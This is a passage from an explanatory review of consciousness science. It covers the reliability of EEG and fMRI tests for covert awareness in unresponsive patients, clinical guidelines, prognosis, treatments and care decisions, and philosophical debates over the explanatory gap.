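All of these inputs are assumptions. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that the 15% comes from a 2019 study in which Jan Claassen's team looked for responses to commands in the EEGs of 104 unresponsive patients. That was the share who tested positive, which may include false positives and excludes any aware patients the test missed. The 38% comes from Bodien's patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside, and awareness may be easier or harder to detect in patients who can do neither. The 5% is the error rate researchers conventionally aim for, and the 23% comes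 from one rebuilt EEG method.

The example still shows how much depends on the false-positive rate. If the rate is 5%, a positive result raises the chance that a patient is aware from 15% to 57%. If the rate is 23%, the chance rises only to 23%. In the second case, about a quarter of all patients would test positive, the same share as in Bodien's study, but most of those who tested positive would not be aware. The centres in Bodien's study used many methods, including fMRI, so the example does not show that most of their positive results were false. But researchers cannot tell from the share of positive results how many patients are aware until they know how often each method is wrong.

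The chance that a patient is aware also depends on other evidence. If doctors already put that chance at 50%, based on a complex brain response to a magnetic pulse, a positive result would raise it to 88% with the lower false-positive rate and 62% with the higher one.

Repeating the test can help or harm, depending on how doctors combine the results. If they require two positive results, the chance of awareness in the original example rises to 91% with a false-positive rate of 5%, or to 33% with a rate of 23%. If they accept a positive result on either occasion, those false-positive rates rise to almost 10% and 41%. These figures assume that errors on the two occasions are unrelated, but errors may well be related, because a patient with tense muscles one day may also have them the next.

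### Controlling a tone

In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* announced a study in the journal *Brain*, again led by Claassen. In earlier tests, researchers had analysed the recording after the patient finished. In this study, a computer analysed the EEG as it came in and let patients hear the effect of what they were doing.

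Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes the procedure in 41 intensive-care patients who had recent brain injuries and did not respond to staff. Each patient heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to raise or lower it by trying to open and close their hands. The voice encouraged them when the tone changed and congratulated them when it reached the target. Only days after their injuries, and after brief training, about one in three could control the tone. They included every patient in whom a separate test had found cognitive motor dissociation.

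That agreement is encouraging after the near-total lack of agreement between fMRI and EEG in Bodien's study. But a patient's EEG could contain the same misleading drift in both tests, so the tests may share some errors. The tone task identified a larger share of patients than the 15% that Claassen's team found in 2019. Immediate feedback may help patients stay on task and learn what works, or the new task may be easier to pass by luck. Comparing the results with sessions in which patients hear the tone but are not asked to change it would help distinguish these explanations.

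Communication requires more than moving a tone up and down. To answer a question, a patient must understand it, choose an answer and reliably produce the right signal. Claassen hopes that later versions will let patients say whether they are hungry or in pain.

### What following a command proves about experience

A patient who really follows one of these instructions must understand it, remember it, keep doing the mental task for up to half a minute, stop on cue and start again. Doing this is good evidence of access consciousness, because the patient is using information to control what they do, even though the action is only mental.

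Inferring experience from this is less certain but still reasonable. Unconscious processing in other experiments has been much more limited, as when a masked word slightly speeds up a later decision. People with blindsight can act on things they say they do not see, but they consciously hear the request to guess. The closest exception may be patients who squeeze a hand on command during surgery, but a single squeeze is brief and requires far less than repeatedly imagining a game of tennis.

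If a spoken answer is good enough evidence of experience in a healthy person, a reliable answer through a scanner should count for nearly as much in a patient. Someone who thinks that people can access information without experiencing anything may doubt the patient's answer, but the same doubt applies to the spoken one. The weak point in the scanner evidence is usually whether the patient really responded.

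Even a genuine response does not show whether the patient is in pain, is aware between tests or knows where they are. Yes-or-no questions could help with some of this, but researchers could not check an answer about pain the way they could check the answers Monti's patient gave.

### Why no response proves little

A conscious patient can fail the test for many reasons. The patient may be deaf, no longer able to understand language, or asleep when the test begins. Some will forget the instruction or tire after a few seconds, and others may not want to take part. The signal may also be too weak for the equipment, or the analysis too strict. Bodien's centres chose strict methods to limit false positives, even though this meant missing more conscious patients.

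Fully conscious people can also fail tests that look for awareness in brain activity. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes an EEG interface that people control by listening for either "yes" or "no" in a stream of both words. Seventeen of 18 healthy people could use it, but none of three patients with locked-in syndrome from brainstem damage could. In another study group, researchers asked 47 awake people who had recently had a stroke to imagine hand movements. When Gorenshtein and colleagues analysed this group, one published method detected a response in only nine people, although nobody could check how many had actually imagined the movements.

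Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no experiences. Babies cannot follow an instruction to imagine tennis, yet few people conclude that they have no experiences. In the worked example, a negative result lowered the chance of awareness only from 15% to 10% or 12%, because the test misses 62% of aware patients.

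## How hospitals use the findings: diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and decisions about care

Doctors still diagnose unresponsive patients mainly by watching what they do. US and European guidelines permit brain scans and EEG when behaviour leaves the diagnosis in doubt, and patients who show signs of consciousness on these tests regain some independence more often than those who don't. So far, research on the correlates of consciousness has improved diagnosis and prognosis more than treatment.

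### Examining behaviour

Specialists usually rely on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items covering hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. An examiner might ask the patient to look at a cup, press on a fingernail to see whether the other hand moves to the spot, or move a mirror slowly in front of the patient's face. A single response can be enough for a diagnosis. A patient whose eyes follow the mirror counts as minimally conscious, even if every other response is a reflex. A patient who reliably answers simple questions or uses everyday objects properly has emerged from the minimally conscious state.

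Small details of the examination can affect what doctors find. They detect eye-following about 1.5 times as often with a mirror as with other objects, according to Kondziella, Bender and colleagues (2020) in *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*. Kondziella, Bender and colleagues also advise doctors to lift the eyelids of patients whose eyes stay closed, because someone with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only the eyes.

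Doctors often miss signs of awareness when they examine patients without a fixed procedure. In 2009, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues used the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised to re-examine 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed on a diagnosis of vegetative state, and found that 18 (41%) were minimally conscious. *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations Summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) also puts diagnostic error at around 40%. Doctors can miss awareness because some patients are too drowsy to respond during the visit, and others cannot understand speech, see or move. The 41% figure measures how often the scale disagreed with the medical teams. The scale itself depends largely on movement, so the figure leaves out any aware patients whom both missed.

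One session with the scale is not enough, because patients' responses come and go. Kondziella and colleagues cite a study of 123 patients in which the diagnosis was wrong in 36% of cases after one session and in 5% after five. They suggest five sessions over several days. With more sessions, examiners have more chances to see a real sign, but also to mistake a reflex for one.

The full Coma Recovery Scale takes 15 to 60 minutes, which intensive-care staff can rarely spare, so they often use the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick rating of eye opening, speech and movement. Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga (2026), in *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*, consider the Glasgow scale too crude to detect subtle signs of consciousness. They recommend a shortened version of the Coma Recovery Scale, which researchers have so far validated at only one site.

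### What the guidelines say about brain tests

The US and European guidelines differ in how readily they would have doctors add fMRI or EEG.

| | US guideline (2018) | European guideline (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Mainly those at least 28 days after injury | Any stage, including coma in intensive care |
| fMRI or EEG during a mental task | Doctors "may" use it if repeated examinations leave doubt, or if another problem could be hiding awareness | Doctors should consider it for patients who follow no commands at the bedside (weak recommendation) |
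| Ordinary EEG, read by eye | Too little evidence for or against routine use to detect awareness | Strong recommendation |
| Brain test suggests awareness, behaviour does not | Doctors may re-examine the patient often and delay cuts to rehabilitation | Doctors should diagnose the highest level that any method reveals |

In the US guideline, "may" is the weakest of three grades, below "should" and "must". Giacino and colleagues reasoned that most patients with a diagnosis of vegetative state test negative, so wide use of the tests would seldom change a diagnosis. The UK's Royal College of Physicians is more restrictive and, according to *The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness*, excludes such tests from routine care unless the result would change how doctors manage the patient.

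Kondziella and colleagues illustrate their approach with the case of a 27-year-old woman with a brain haemorrhage. Six examinations found no sign of awareness, but her response to a magnetic pulse gave a perturbational complexity index of 0.38, above the usual cut-off of 0.31. A year after the evaluation, she was minimally conscious and severely disabled. The case illustrates how a brain test can add information to an examination, but her later improvement does not show that she was conscious during the test.

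When doctors base a diagnosis on the highest level of consciousness that any test shows, they are less likely to miss patients whose awareness only one test can detect. But each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Kondziella and colleagues argue that doctors should regard an unresponsive patient who follows commands in a scanner as conscious, rather than dismiss the result as a false positive. That is right if the response is genuine, but Gorenshtein and colleagues have since shown that some EEG methods often give positive results when nobody has given a command.

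Neither guideline takes account of the largest study of hidden command-following, in which Bodien and colleagues reported results from 353 patients. The American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed its *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018) on 12 July 2024, a month before the study was published. The European guideline dates from 2020, and Schnakers and colleagues still cited that version in November 2025.

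### The 2025 consensus on a name

In 2024, Schnakers and colleagues asked experts what to call hidden command-following and how to define it. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They contacted 300 people, of whom 96 took part and 75 completed both rounds. About half of the participants worked in Europe and a third in the United States. Most were clinical scientists, and nearly two-thirds worked in rehabilitation.

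By the end, 87% agreed on the name "covert awareness", above the 75% that the researchers required. The group also agreed to define it as describing patients with a disorder of consciousness who do not communicate through speech or gesture, but who may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity. "Cognitive motor dissociation" fell short at 73%, and critics thought the name wrongly implied intact thinking. The group rejected "functional locked-in syndrome" because it could be confused with locked-in syndrome itself.

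American experts did not reach consensus on two parts of the definition. Neither the American nor the European group, taken separately, reached consensus on preferring "covert awareness" to similar names such as "covert consciousness". More importantly for patients, the survey did not cover which test doctors should use or what they should do with the result. Only 28% of these specialists said they used tests that require a mental task, so such testing is presumably even rarer in ordinary hospitals.

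### Predicting recovery

The best-known evidence that hidden command-following predicts recovery comes from Claassen's 2019 study of 104 unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries. EEGs showed responses to commands in 16 of them. A year later, the researchers knew the outcomes for all 16 and for 84 of the other 88.

| EEG result soon after the injury | Independent after a year | Not independent after a year |
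|---|---|---|
| Hidden command-following | 7 (44%) | 9 (56%) |
| No response found | 12 (14%) | 72 (86%) |

"Independent" meant able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day, so it included some people with severe disabilities. *Can she hear me?*, by the neuropalliative specialist Alice Hawkins, describes patients with hidden command-following as more than four times as likely to become independent. They were about three times as likely, since 7 of 16 became independent, compared with 12 of the 84 who tested negative. The larger figure matches the ratio of the odds, which were 7 to 9 and 12 to 72. Because the first group had only 16 patients, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Of the 19 people who became independent, 12 had tested negative, so a negative result is a poor reason to give up on a patient.

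The association does not show that awareness causes recovery. Patients who pass the test can still hear, understand and concentrate, so they probably have less brain damage, which would improve their outlook whether or not they were aware during the test. Doctors and families may also treat patients differently if they seem more likely to recover. Testing whether awareness itself helps would require changing it while keeping the injury the same, which nobody knows how to do.

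A sign can help predict a patient's outcome without causing it. For vegetative patients with head injuries, Giacino and colleagues list other useful signs, none of which requires the patient to follow a command. Favorable signs include a P300 wave and an EEG that changes in response to stimulation two to three months after the injury. Damage to the corpus callosum or upper brainstem suggests a worse outcome.

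Late recovery is also more common than doctors once thought. Giacino and colleagues cite a study that included 17 people with head injuries who still could not follow commands after a year. Eight regained the ability within the next four years. The US guideline therefore replaced the term "permanent vegetative state" with "chronic vegetative state". Doctors using the new term should also state how long the condition has lasted. Most people who recover this late remain severely disabled.

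### Treatments

Amantadine has the strongest evidence of any drug. In a 2012 trial, Giacino, John Whyte and colleagues studied 184 people who were vegetative or minimally conscious 4 to 16 weeks after a head injury. They randomly assigned each person to amantadine or a placebo for four weeks. Those on amantadine improved faster than the placebo group during treatment, but more slowly in the two weeks after it stopped. By the end of those six weeks, both groups had improved by similar amounts. The drug therefore seems to speed recovery, but the trial did not show that it changes how far people eventually recover.

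The US guideline recommends amantadine for this group of patients unless there is a medical reason to avoid it. The review *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness* counts 34 studies of the drug with 1,235 patients, but only 11 were randomised trials. Evidence for other causes of injury is weaker. *The Use of Amantadine in a Nontraumatic Disorder of Consciousness* lists insomnia, agitation and anxiety as common side effects and notes that many teams stop the drug if they see no clear benefit within about two to four weeks.

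Doctors have also tried stimulating the central thalamus, the region whose stimulation roused anaesthetised monkeys. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on a 38-year-old man who had been minimally conscious for six years. They implanted electrodes in his thalamus and, over six months, alternated periods with the current on and off without telling him or his assessors which was which. He responded more consistently, controlled his limbs better and ate more by mouth when the current was on. The comparison makes spontaneous recovery an unlikely explanation, but the study involved only one man, and the treatment requires surgery deep in the brain.

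Focused ultrasound can reach the thalamus without surgery. Martin Monti and colleagues reported in 2016 that a 25-year-old man improved markedly in the days after treatment. But he was treated only 19 days after his injury, when many patients improve anyway. In 2021 researchers treated three people with much older injuries, and two improved. Neither report included a comparison group given sham treatment, so the evidence is weaker than for electrodes.

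Only the thalamic treatments grew out of research on how the brain sustains consciousness, and they are based on knowledge of arousal, which may enable experience rather than be a correlate of it. Amantadine began as an influenza drug and later became a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Doctors tried it after brain injury because it increases the effects of dopamine. None of the three treatments depends on knowing where in the cortex the contents of consciousness arise.

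### Pain relief and everyday care

A positive test strengthens the case for treating a patient's pain, but a negative or unclear result hardly weakens it, because the tests detect whether patients follow commands, not whether they feel pain. In 1994 a US task force said that people in a persistent vegetative state could not consciously feel pain. Giacino and colleagues now advise doctors to look for signs of pain and treat it whenever they have reasonable cause to suspect it, whatever the patient's level of consciousness. They also advise telling families that nobody knows how much these patients feel.

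Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider preventive pain relief for everyone with a disorder of consciousness. But strong painkillers can make patients drowsy, which interferes with rehabilitation and may hide signs of awareness. She recommends that doctors keep weighing these risks against the need for pain relief as the patient's condition changes.

Suspected awareness can also change ordinary care. At Lausanne University Hospital, staff look for subtle signs of intention that the Coma Recovery Scale may miss. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* (Rodriguez Mateos, Diserens and colleagues, 2025) describes ten patients whom staff judged to be aware from these signs. Therapists asked relatives about each patient's habits and interests, and used the answers to set 33 of 251 care goals, such as using an electric razor or preparing a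 favourite drink. All 11 staff members interviewed said the questionnaires helped them build trust with patients and families. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the questionnaires improved recovery.

### Talking with families

Relatives often ask whether the patient can hear them. After a positive test, a doctor can say that the patient probably understood an instruction that day, but not that the patient follows every conversation or is free of distress. The doctor can say only that no response was found if the test is negative. Hawkins cites a patient who failed an fMRI test and later recovered enough to explain that she had understood the task and tried to do it. An unclear result, such as a response in one session but not the next, is a reason to repeat the test before relying on it.

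When there is good evidence that a patient is aware, some families find visits more meaningful, while others are horrified that the patient may be conscious and suffering. Hawkins notes that doctors have little professional guidance on how to discuss these results. In one recent study she cites, people making decisions for patients found the tests helpful, particularly when a positive result suggested a better long-term outlook.

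### Withdrawing life support

Decisions about life support often come before doctors can make a reliable diagnosis. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes the first 28 days after injury as the period when doctors and families consider whether to continue life support. Hudson and colleagues add that the decision about a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck for long-term breathing support, typically comes within 7 to 10 days.

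An early decision to withdraw life support can make a bad prognosis come true. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of severe head injury in which 32% of patients died in hospital, and 70% of those deaths (about 22% of all patients) followed the withdrawal of life support. The hospital where a patient was treated predicted withdrawal better than the patient's age or early neurological signs did, which suggests that local habits had a large influence. These deaths also count as failures to recover in the statistics, which can make the next patient's outlook seem worse than it is. The US guideline therefore states that doctors "must" avoid suggesting in the first 28 days after injury that everyone with a disorder of consciousness has a poor prognosis.

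A positive test is a good reason to wait, because patients who test positive have a better outlook and may eventually be able to take part in the decision. However, Hawkins reports that about 60% of patients with hidden command-following do not recover even partial independence. Some people would also consider being aware but unable to communicate worse than being unconscious, so if a patient had said so, a positive result could strengthen the case for stopping treatment. Patients can rarely make the decision themselves, because it requires discussing risks and alternatives, which takes much more than answering yes or no through a scanner.

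A negative test should count for almost nothing as a reason for withdrawing life support, because most of the patients in Bodien and colleagues' study who could follow commands or speak at the bedside also failed it. Doctors would do better to base the decision on the patient's known wishes, the injury and the trend over repeated examinations. If those leave real doubt, an uncertain test result is no reason to decide quickly.

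### Whether to test everyone

Supporters of routine testing argue that doctors cannot tell from behaviour which patients have hidden awareness, so testing only when someone suspects it will miss people. Patients who are aware also have a strong claim to pain relief, company and a chance to communicate, which nobody can meet without recognising it. Some ethicists argue that doctors should presume every unresponsive patient is conscious, because neglecting a conscious person is worse than talking to an unconscious one. If staff followed that rule, a test would change everyday care less than its supporters expect, and would mainly help with prognosis and communication.

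Cost and limited access are reasons not to test everyone. Farisco and colleagues describe the technology as expensive and sometimes impractical. EEG is cheaper than fMRI, but hospitals still need people who can design the task and analyse the recording. *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness*, a study in Argentina, describes a more affordable approach, in which staff examine the patient at the bedside at least five times over two weeks, then use fMRI or EEG if it is available and they suspect hidden awareness. For hospitals with little money, repeated examinations with a free scale are probably the better first investment, because they correct many diagnoses without a scanner.

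Errors matter more when a result could decide whether a patient lives. A false positive may lead a family to continue treatment for years because they believe the patient is listening, while a false negative may lead a family to stop treatment. If doctors withheld the results of experimental tests to avoid these harms, as some might prefer, families would make irreversible decisions without information that their doctors have. A better policy is to explain before the test what each result could and could not mean, use a method with a known false-positive rate, and confirm a positive result before presenting it as a diagnosis. If the method's error rate is unknown, doctors should tell the family that too.

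## Whether correlates can explain experience

Doctors can use a brain response to predict recovery without knowing why the response accompanies awareness. To explain experience, researchers must first get from correlates to a mechanism, meaning the working parts of the brain that produce or constitute an experience, and then explain why that mechanism comes with any experience at all. Many philosophers doubt that neuroscience can take the second step, and they call the apparent failure the explanatory gap. The response of the fusiform gyrus to faces is a useful test case for both steps because researchers have recorded it, disrupted it and found it in people who did not notice the face.

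### Causes, parts and effects

Suppose a patch of cortex is active whenever a person sees a face and quiet otherwise. The activity could be a cause of the experience, part of the process that makes it up, or an effect of it. Recordings would look much the same in all three cases. Timing helps only a little, because researchers rely on people's reports to learn when an experience began, and these are far less precise than electrode recordings. Real correlations are also rarely as clean as in this example. *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a preprint in which awareness of an image did not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it.

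Interfering with the activity gives better evidence. When Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed current through the fusiform gyrus, patients saw faces distort. Unless the current worked by spreading elsewhere, activity there cannot be only an effect of seeing faces, but it could still be a cause of the experience rather than part of it. Pressing on the eyeball also changes what a person sees, and nobody thinks the experience happens in the eye. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* argues that experiments combining stimulation with inhibition might identify some of the neural activity that makes up consciousness, but not all of it. The rest of the brain has to keep working during any such experiment, which makes it hard to tell how much the rest contributes.

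Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, trace part of the problem to the definition of a correlate, which requires a minimal set of events sufficient for an experience. The usual experiment cannot find such a set because it compares two experiences, such as seeing a face and seeing a house, and cancels out everything that both need. What remains is sufficient for seeing a face only in someone who is awake and has an otherwise intact brain. *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (2007) points out that the intact brain matters because the fusiform gyrus can respond to faces that patients with neglect do not notice.

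Block and Chalmers deal with this by separating the total correlate, which guarantees the experience, from its core, which distinguishes one experience from another. Klein and colleagues reply that the core alone is then not sufficient for anything, so scientists are looking for something that doesn't fit their own definition.

### Looking for difference-makers

Klein and colleagues propose that researchers look for difference-makers instead. A brain variable R is a difference-maker for some aspect of experience E if intervening on R, with everything else relevant held fixed, would change E. The claim always involves a contrast, namely that the experience is E₁ rather than E₂ because R is in state R₁ rather than R₂.

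Faces show why the contrast is useful. The cells that represent faces seem to work as a group, with a different mixture of responses for each face. A simplified version with two dimensions would be:

pattern = average face + *a* × (age) + *b* × (friendliness)

Raising *a* would make the face look older, and lowering *b* would make it look more suspicious. The same cells affect how old and how friendly the face looks, so it makes little sense to look for a separate set of cells as the correlate of each.

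According to Klein and colleagues, researchers searching for correlates tacitly assume that experience works like a Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push coloured pegs into a lit board to make a picture. The colour at each point depends on one peg, regardless of the others, and a stronger bulb brightens them all. If experience worked this way, each element would depend on a single piece of brain activity, which would have the same effect whatever else the person was experiencing and whether they were dreaming or awake.

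They see little reason to assume any of this and point to genetics, which advanced by giving up the idea of one gene per trait. One human mutation causes infertility, frequent upper-airway infections and, in about half of cases, a heart on the right side of the body. The mutation affects cilia, tiny hair-like structures on cells, and this odd combination of effects helped researchers work out what cilia do.

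Some evidence suggests that the neural basis of consciousness is similarly varied. In *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Biyu He argues that even within vision, the location, timing and flow of the relevant brain activity vary with circumstances, so a search for one general correlate may fail. Differences in what experimenters ask people to report could explain some of that variation, but probably not all of it.

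Difference-makers may be too easy to find, since even a well-lit banana makes a difference to whether someone sees yellow. Klein and colleagues accept that the banana counts, but argue that some difference-makers are more informative than others. Many changes to a banana don't affect its colour, and the colour it appears to have also depends on the lighting. Activity in a colour area of visual cortex is presumably more tightly linked to the colour a person sees. Some difference-makers also act like a switch, and others like a tuning dial. Evidence from coma suggests that the upper brainstem is closer to a switch for experience as a whole, while face cells are closer to a dial.

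The proposal describes the results of most experiments more accurately than the standard definition does. A comparison of faces and houses can reveal what makes the difference between those two experiences, but not everything that seeing a face requires. Klein and colleagues prefer to count both causes and parts, so the proposal does not separate them. It gives researchers a better way to collect the facts that a mechanism must explain, but they still have to find the mechanism.

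### Whether neural activity can match an experience

Chalmers required a content correlate to represent what the person experiences. Noë and Thompson (2004) call this the matching-content doctrine and reject it. Neuroscientists usually describe what a cell represents by its receptive field, the kind of stimulus in a particular place that makes it fire. A cell might respond to vertical lines in one small patch of the view. But a person who sees a vertical line sees it standing out from a background, in some direction from where they are, as something they could look at more closely. Noë and Thompson argue that these two kinds of content are too different to match, and conclude that there are no content correlates in Chalmers's sense.

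The same difficulty arises with the fusiform gyrus. It responds more to faces than to houses, so researchers label its content "face". But the experience of seeing a face is always more specific than that label. For example, someone might see a particular person, lit from one side, in front of a wall, looking back at them.

*Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness*, a published comment, replies that each of their arguments rests on two premises, that the doctrine implies some further claim and that this claim is false. According to the comment, every argument has at least one false premise. A neuroscientist could also answer that receptive fields only crudely describe what a cell contributes, and that a large population of cells might represent the line, its background and its direction together.

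That answer is reasonable, but it depends on future findings, and the objection is still a good one against anyone who calls an area the correlate of seeing faces because it responds most to faces. The objection is weaker against claims about difference-makers, because a change in the fusiform gyrus can change how a face looks even if nothing there matches the whole experience.

### Theories that predict the same measurements

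A theory of consciousness should say which of the many difference-makers matter, and why. To choose between theories, researchers need measurements for which the theories predict different results. In an October 2026 paper, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige reviewed what supporters of different theories have committed themselves to, comparing 12 accounts on ten things an experiment could measure, such as activity in the cortex, how well people judge their own perceptions, and whether the content of an experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

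Ten of the accounts concern what makes a perception conscious on a given occasion. Six of them include an explicit prediction about the cortical activity that marks conscious access, and the auditors inferred a similar prediction for three more. Only one of the ten includes an explicit prediction about how many possible actions are competing at the time.

The experiments were just as concentrated. The auditors counted 45 experiments in 23 publications that addressed a theory. Of those experiments, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures and none used material chosen for being pleasant or unpleasant. Under a looser rule for including studies, 6 of 57 experiments used such material. An older survey that *Consciousness science* cites found that only 35% of experiments had been designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% challenged a theory.

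New measurements would not necessarily help, because a result with unpleasant pictures can't count against a theory whose supporters have said nothing about such pictures. Apart from the familiar dispute over the cortex, the audit found one possible disagreement between theories. Two related theories imply that conflicts confined to automatic bodily functions never involve consciousness, while other accounts seem to imply that they can. However, that reading of the other accounts is the auditors' own, and nobody yet has a validated way to detect awareness of internal bodily signals without asking the person.

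The audit has weaknesses, most of which Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige disclose. They chose the theories and experiments themselves. The second coder, who agreed with the first on 115 of 120 classifications, was one of the two authors. Three of the ten measurements overlap with a theory of their own, and when they switched to another group's list of 12 dimensions, each dimension had a commitment from at least one theory. So the apparent gaps depend partly on how one divides up the possible measurements. The more important finding, that theories crowd around cortical activity, does not depend on those three measurements. When supporters of two quite different mechanisms expect the same brain activity, recording that activity will not show which mechanism is at work.

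### Whether experience is a continuous stream

Researchers also need to know when an experience is happening before they can say which brain activity accompanies it. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who ran the experiment with hidden squares, blame the field's slow progress on a common and rarely questioned belief that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. They suggest that experience may instead have an uneven, offbeat rhythm, like ragtime.

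People have long disagreed about whether experience is continuous. *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* contrasts the psychologist William James, who held that experience feels continuous even across gaps, with the Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition. They held that it seems continuous only to an untrained observer, and that closer examination reveals separate moments.

The Cogitate study assumed that people experience a face for as long as it stays on the screen. If experience instead comes in separate moments, that weakens the case that the correlate is visual activity lasting as long as the picture, and strengthens the case for a brief burst. People's reports may not settle whether it does, because a series of moments that each included a sense of continuity might seem continuous to the person having them.

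### Levine's argument from pain and heat

Imagine that researchers have solved all these problems and know every cause, part and effect of seeing a face. The philosopher Joseph Levine argued that something would still be missing. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared two identity claims: that heat is the motion of molecules, and that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals. Philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical process turns out to be pain.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

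1. An identity claim is fully explanatory if the physical facts make sense of everything in our concept of the thing.
2. Our concept of heat is a concept of what heat does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand. Physics explains how moving molecules do this.
3. Our concept of pain includes what pain does, such as making us avoid injury, and the firing of C-fibres might explain that.
4. Our concept of pain also includes how pain feels. Nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it should feel like that and not some other way.
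5. Therefore the claim about pain leaves something unexplained that the claim about heat does not.

Levine agrees that molecules don't explain the feeling of warmth. This doesn't undermine his contrast between heat and pain, because the feeling is a state of the person and so, like pain, remains unexplained.

Levine was adapting an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who concluded that pain cannot be a physical process. Levine drew the weaker conclusion that pain might well be the firing of C-fibres, but we would not understand how it could be. Carruthers notes in *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* that philosophers who accept the gap disagree about whether it supports dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical. Chalmers is among those who think it does, and Levine is among those who do not.

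The link between brain and feeling may simply be a basic fact. Physics also has basic facts, and Levine gives the example of the gravitational constant, which he thought did not follow from any deeper law. But he found it odd that a basic fact should appear only in things as complicated as brains, when everything else at that scale seems to follow from simpler physics.

### Chalmers's argument from functions

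In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers reached a similar place by asking what kind of explanation neuroscience provides:

1. Scientists explain how a system performs a function by describing a mechanism that performs it.
2. Telling faces apart, reporting them, paying attention to them and acting on them are all functions.
3. After scientists have explained every such function, they can still ask why performing it comes with experience.
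4. Therefore explaining the functions does not, by itself, explain experience.

Chalmers called explaining the functions the "easy problems", although he thought solving them might take a century or two, and the remaining question the hard problem. The hard problem applies to theories as well as to single findings. GNWT could fully explain how information about a face becomes available throughout the brain, and a critic could still ask why availability should feel like anything. Forti (2024) raises this objection to GNWT in *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision*.

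Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People who think experience is just a set of functions say the question has already been answered, even if it still feels open. Chalmers thinks it really is open, and proposes that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, tied to physical processes by basic laws. One such law might connect a process involving the fusiform gyrus with seeing faces. We could use it to make predictions, but nothing would explain the law itself, and Levine found that kind of basic fact odd.

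### Papineau: identities need no explanation

The philosopher David Papineau believes the gap is an artefact of how people think. He argues on causal grounds for physicalism, the view that mental states are physical. Physical events in the brain seem to have sufficient physical causes, so if a pain were something extra, it could not make anyone reach for an aspirin. He concludes that the pain is the brain process, or at least some broader physical or functional state that the brain process realises.

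Papineau (2010) argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* that identities don't need explaining. We can sensibly ask why one man had the names Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. In the same way, if pain is a certain kind of neural firing, it is a mistake to ask why the two go together.

Papineau argues that people still ask why brain processes produce experience because nobody, himself included, can quite believe that the two are identical. As evidence, he notes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that even physicalists write that brain processes "give rise to" experience. That phrase fits a cause and a separate effect, such as fire and smoke, but not two names for the same thing, such as sodium chloride and salt.

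Many philosophers explain the sense of mystery differently. They think someone who knew enough physics could work out that salt is sodium chloride, but could never work out that a certain kind of neural firing is pain. Papineau replies that nineteenth-century chemists did not work out from physics what salt was either. They noticed that salt and sodium chloride turned up in the same places with the same causes and effects, and that was enough to leave nobody puzzled.

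Papineau also responds to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about someone who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colours. She would apparently learn something when she first saw red. Papineau thinks she would gain a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew about, much as a person might learn a second name for someone.

For faces, the reply works only once researchers have found the right process. A fusiform response alone is a poor candidate, since GK's visual cortex responded to faces he did not notice. The experience might be identical to a wider pattern of activity, but the claim that identities need no explanation does not help researchers work out which pattern. A critic can also argue that people may find the identity hard to believe because nothing about neurons makes sense of the feeling. People's resistance to the identity is consistent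 with both this explanation and Papineau's.

### Dennett and Frankish: the problem is an illusion

Papineau thinks experiences are real physical states that people mistakenly take for something more. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* examines his position, which it takes to be that our own ways of thinking about consciousness confuse us. Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish go further. According to The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness*, Frankish argues that we systematically misrepresent our experiences as having phenomenal properties, the supposed ineffable feel of seeing red or being in pain. Dennett compared the hard problem to vitalism, the old belief that living things need a special life force.

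Illusionists accept that people see faces and that pain is bad, but they deny that these states have the special feel that creates the hard problem. They must then explain why people are so convinced that the states do have it. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) describes Dennett's method, which was to collect what people say about their experiences without assuming that it is true.

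On this view, researchers should ask how a fusiform response leads a person to judge, and insist, that a face has a certain indescribable look, rather than why the response comes with the look of a face. A mechanism could explain how the response produces that judgment. Experimenters try to remove judging and reporting from their results, but these might be part of what needs explaining.

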